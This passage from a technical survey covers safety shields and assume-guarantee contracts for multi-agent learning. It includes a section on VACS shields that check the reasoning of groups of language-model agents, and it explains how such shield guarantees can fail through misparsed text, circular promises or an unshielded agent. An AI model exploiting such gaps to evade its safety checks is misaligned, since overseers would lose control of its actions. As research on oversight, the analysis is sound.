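| Connector (routes on a grid) | Keep each agent's reserved route clear | No | 4,097 | 81 |
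| Pressure Plate | Keep a way back open for the runner | No | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE (warehouse robots) | Don't block a robot carrying a requested shelf | No | 1,369 | 16 |

In Connector, for example, an agent can't force another agent off the route reserved for it. No shield for the route's owner can therefore keep the route clear, so the other agent has to guarantee that it will stay off.

In environments where independent shields exist, agents with contracts earned higher rewards than agents with ordinary shields, and their rewards approached those of a centrally controlled, shielded team. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, not counting the time needed to build the library. The experiments provide less evidence about choosing contracts during learning, because Pressure Plate had only one certified contract and the library never kept more than two contracts stricter than the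 global safety rule in any environment.

The method also doesn't solve the problem of size, because the certification examines the joint state of all the agents, as a central shield does, and the promise automata add further states. The test environments had only two or three learning agents each. The test platoon had three cars, speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps of at most 20, making it far smaller than the ten-car platoon for which Brorholt and colleagues computed a shield in seconds. A designer who can put the promises in order can therefore handle many more agents, while certifying the promises together allows agents to depend on each other.

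### Bounding the probability of success

Both of these methods need a model of everything that can happen. Kazemi and colleagues instead train each agent from samples and bound the probability that all agents meet their specifications. For two agents with specifications φ₁ and φ₂, they prove that

P(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ≥ v₁ · v₂.

The value v₁ is the highest probability with which agent 1 can satisfy φ₁ when agent 2 behaves in the worst way that still satisfies φ₂. The value v₂ is defined in the same way, with the agents' roles swapped. A finite automaton must be able to check each specification, such as "reach the goal" or "stay below 20 cars for 100 steps".

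Each agent learns by playing a game against an imaginary neighbour. In every step of this game:

1. The neighbour chooses a label, such as "between 10 and 20 cars waiting".
2. The agent sees the label and chooses an action.
3. The neighbour chooses the worst exact state that fits the label, such as 20 cars.

The agents therefore need to see each other's labels but not each other's full states. Finding the best policies with this limited information is NP-hard for tasks of fixed length, and no algorithm can solve the problem for tasks without a time limit. Using the game sacrifices some performance but gives each agent a problem it can solve alone.

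The bound becomes weaker as the number of agents grows. If each of nine intersections has a worst-case value of 0.99, the product is 0.99⁹, or about 91%. With sixteen agents at 0.95, it is 44%. The true probability may be much higher, because real neighbours rarely behave in the worst permitted way.

| Task | Specification | Training time on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents on a 4 × 3 grid | Swap places without colliding | 10 minutes |
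| 16 rooms in a ring | Stay between 17 and 23 °C for 40 steps and reach 21 to 22 °C at some point | 10 minutes |
| 9 intersections | Have at most 20 cars waiting at each for 100 steps | 100 minutes |

The researchers exploited symmetry in all three tasks. For example, they trained a policy on three neighbouring rooms and reused it for all sixteen.

The learning algorithm, minimax-Q, provably finds the right values if it tries every action in every state infinitely often. For the rooms and intersections, Kazemi and colleagues used a neural network, which this proof doesn't cover, and estimated success from 1,000 simulated runs. Their method has no shield to block unsafe actions, so the agents can violate their specifications while they learn.

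### Promises to make progress

Mutual reliance is harder to justify for liveness. Filippidis and Murray give an example with two people, Alice and Bob:

Alice: G(b → XF a)

Bob: G(a → XF b)

Alice promises to do a at some point after she sees b, and Bob promises to do b at some point after he sees a. If neither ever does anything, both keep their promises. Induction over time steps can't prove that either will act, because neither promise sets a deadline. But if Bob also had to do b once without waiting for Alice, each would have to keep responding to the other forever.

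The assume-guarantee synthesis described earlier avoids this outcome by requiring the two processes it builds to meet both specifications together. Filippidis and Murray want to build each component separately, so they compute a GR(1) contract for each one. The designer supplies every component's goals, and the algorithm adds the missing assumptions:

1. It computes the states from which all the components could achieve all their goals by cooperating, and forbids every component to leave this set.
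2. For each goal of each component, it computes the states from which that component can reach the goal by its own efforts.
3. If some states from step 1 are missing, it adds liveness assumptions about the other components until none are.

Every assumption added for one component becomes a guarantee for another. The second component must be able to meet that guarantee unconditionally. Otherwise, the contract could be as empty as the one between Alice and Bob.

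Filippidis and Murray prove that this isn't always possible with ordinary GR(1) assumptions about states. In some games, the components could all succeed by cooperating, but their liveness goals depend on each other circularly. They solve this by arranging the work for each goal in stages. Suppose a robot must pass through two doors that another robot opens. While it waits at the first door, it may assume that the other robot will eventually open that door. After passing through, it enters a new stage with a separate assumption about the second door, and the rules prevent it from returning to the earlier stage. The stages thus put the promises in an order, as Brorholt and colleagues do with the agents.

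The computation takes time polynomial in the number of states and linear in the number of recurrence goals. It assumes every component can observe all the variables. Components with several goals must also signal which goal they are pursuing, because otherwise they may keep blocking each other. The resulting contracts are decision diagrams, which synthesis programs can use but people can't easily read.

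### Shields for groups of language models

*VACS* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, September 2026) proposed assumption-guarantee shields for groups of language-model agents that answer questions together. The system first estimates how much weight each agent gives to five criteria: completeness, conciseness, generality, logical soundness and safety. It turns these criteria into rules of the form "if this holds before a step, that must hold after it". When a step in an agent's reasoning breaks a rule, the agent's shield generates alternatives, discards those that fail the check and picks the most suitable of the rest. If none pass, the agent abstains. A weighted vote then determines the group's answer.

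Showing that these separate shields make the whole group consistent requires three proofs. Agent j assumes Aⱼ about the messages it receives, and its shield guarantees Gⱼ.

| Obligation | Meaning | How the paper proposes to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| O1: Aⱼ → Gⱼ for every agent j | Each shield works if the incoming messages are as expected. | Verifying each shield |
| O2: all Gⱼ → all Aⱼ | If all shields work, all messages are as expected. | Checking that the message formats are compatible |
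| O3: all Gⱼ → global consistency | If all shields work, the group's reasoning is consistent. | Induction over rounds in which all agents act together |

O1 and O2 have the same gap as the two traffic lights if they are read as plain implications, because both are true when every assumption and every guarantee is false. They become useful if the starting point is correct and the messages an agent assumes to be correct come from earlier rounds. The fixed rounds make this possible, but the paper's obligations do not mention time steps or an initial condition.

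O1 is the easiest to check, since a shield lets through only steps its verifier has passed. But the verifier works on a structured version of each step, which a program extracts from free text. If the program misreads the text, the proof applies to a statement the agent didn't make. O2 can be checked if the message formats are exactly defined. O3 is harder to check. Suppose one agent concludes that a patient has an infection, and another concludes in the same round that the patient doesn't. Neither contradicts a fact from an earlier round, so both steps may pass, just as two agents may both play 1. The paper mentions a fixed tie-breaking rule, which would have to discard one conclusion. It contains no worked proof of the obligations for any of its benchmarks, and it describes its contribution as a system design rather than a complete formal proof.

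The design also weakens the guarantees on which O3 depends. A shield enforces a rule only if its agent gives the corresponding criterion a weight above a threshold, so an agent with a low safety weight gets a shield without the safety rule. The five weights add up to 1, so at a threshold of 0.4, which the paper reports as the best setting in one test, each shield can enforce at most two of the five rules. Under the paper's formula, higher thresholds remove rules, although the paper describes them as stricter. Applying the safety and soundness rules to every agent, whatever its weights, would fix this.

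| Method | Mathematics | Medicine | Cybersecurity | Logical inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.5% | 78.0% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| Shields only | 94.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 7.8% |
| VACS | 95.0% | 85.4% | 90.0% | 0.0% |

The first three columns of figures give the share of correct answers from groups of four agents that the researchers told to favour different criteria. In a further test on the mathematics questions, removing the shields raised the inconsistency rate from 0% to 14.7% but left accuracy at 95.0%. The shields appear to make the reasoning more consistent without making the answers more accurate. VACS rejected or replaced 96.8% of unsafe actions in tests with adversarial cases. If the shields enforced their rules correctly, the other 3.2% must be cases that the rules didn't cover or that the program misread.

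### When one agent has no shield

An agent that relies on another agent's guarantee is vulnerable if the guarantee fails. Suppose agent 1 may play 1 because agent 2 is supposed to play 0, but agent 2 has no shield to enforce this. If both play 1, the result is unsafe even though agent 1's shield worked correctly. Under the strict rule, agent 1 could only have played 0, which is safe whatever agent 2 does.

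How many guarantees fail depends on how the agents rely on each other. Suppose car 5 loses its shield in the platoon, whose cars are numbered from back to front. Cars 1 to 4 never relied on car 5, so their guarantees still hold. Cars 6 to 9 relied on it directly or indirectly, so a crash between cars 5 and 6 can invalidate all of their guarantees. If all the guarantees depend on each other, one unshielded agent can invalidate them all. The proof of Adalat and colleagues requires every agent to choose from its list at every step, and the lists are defined only for states inside the certified set. Once an unshielded agent has taken the system outside that set, the other agents' shields have no list to apply.

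In Kazemi and colleagues' method, the unshielded agent corresponds to an agent with an arbitrary policy. If that policy might never satisfy the agent's specification, the agent's factor in the product is 0, so the bound for the whole group is also 0.

A designer who knows in advance that an agent will have no shield can treat it as part of the environment, as Brorholt and colleagues do with the front car. The other agents' shields must then ensure safety whatever that agent does. This restores the guarantee where such shields exist, but the other agents lose the actions that depended on the unshielded agent's promise. In the two-agent example, agent 1 could only play 0. In the platoon, no shield could exist for a car with an unshielded driver behind it.
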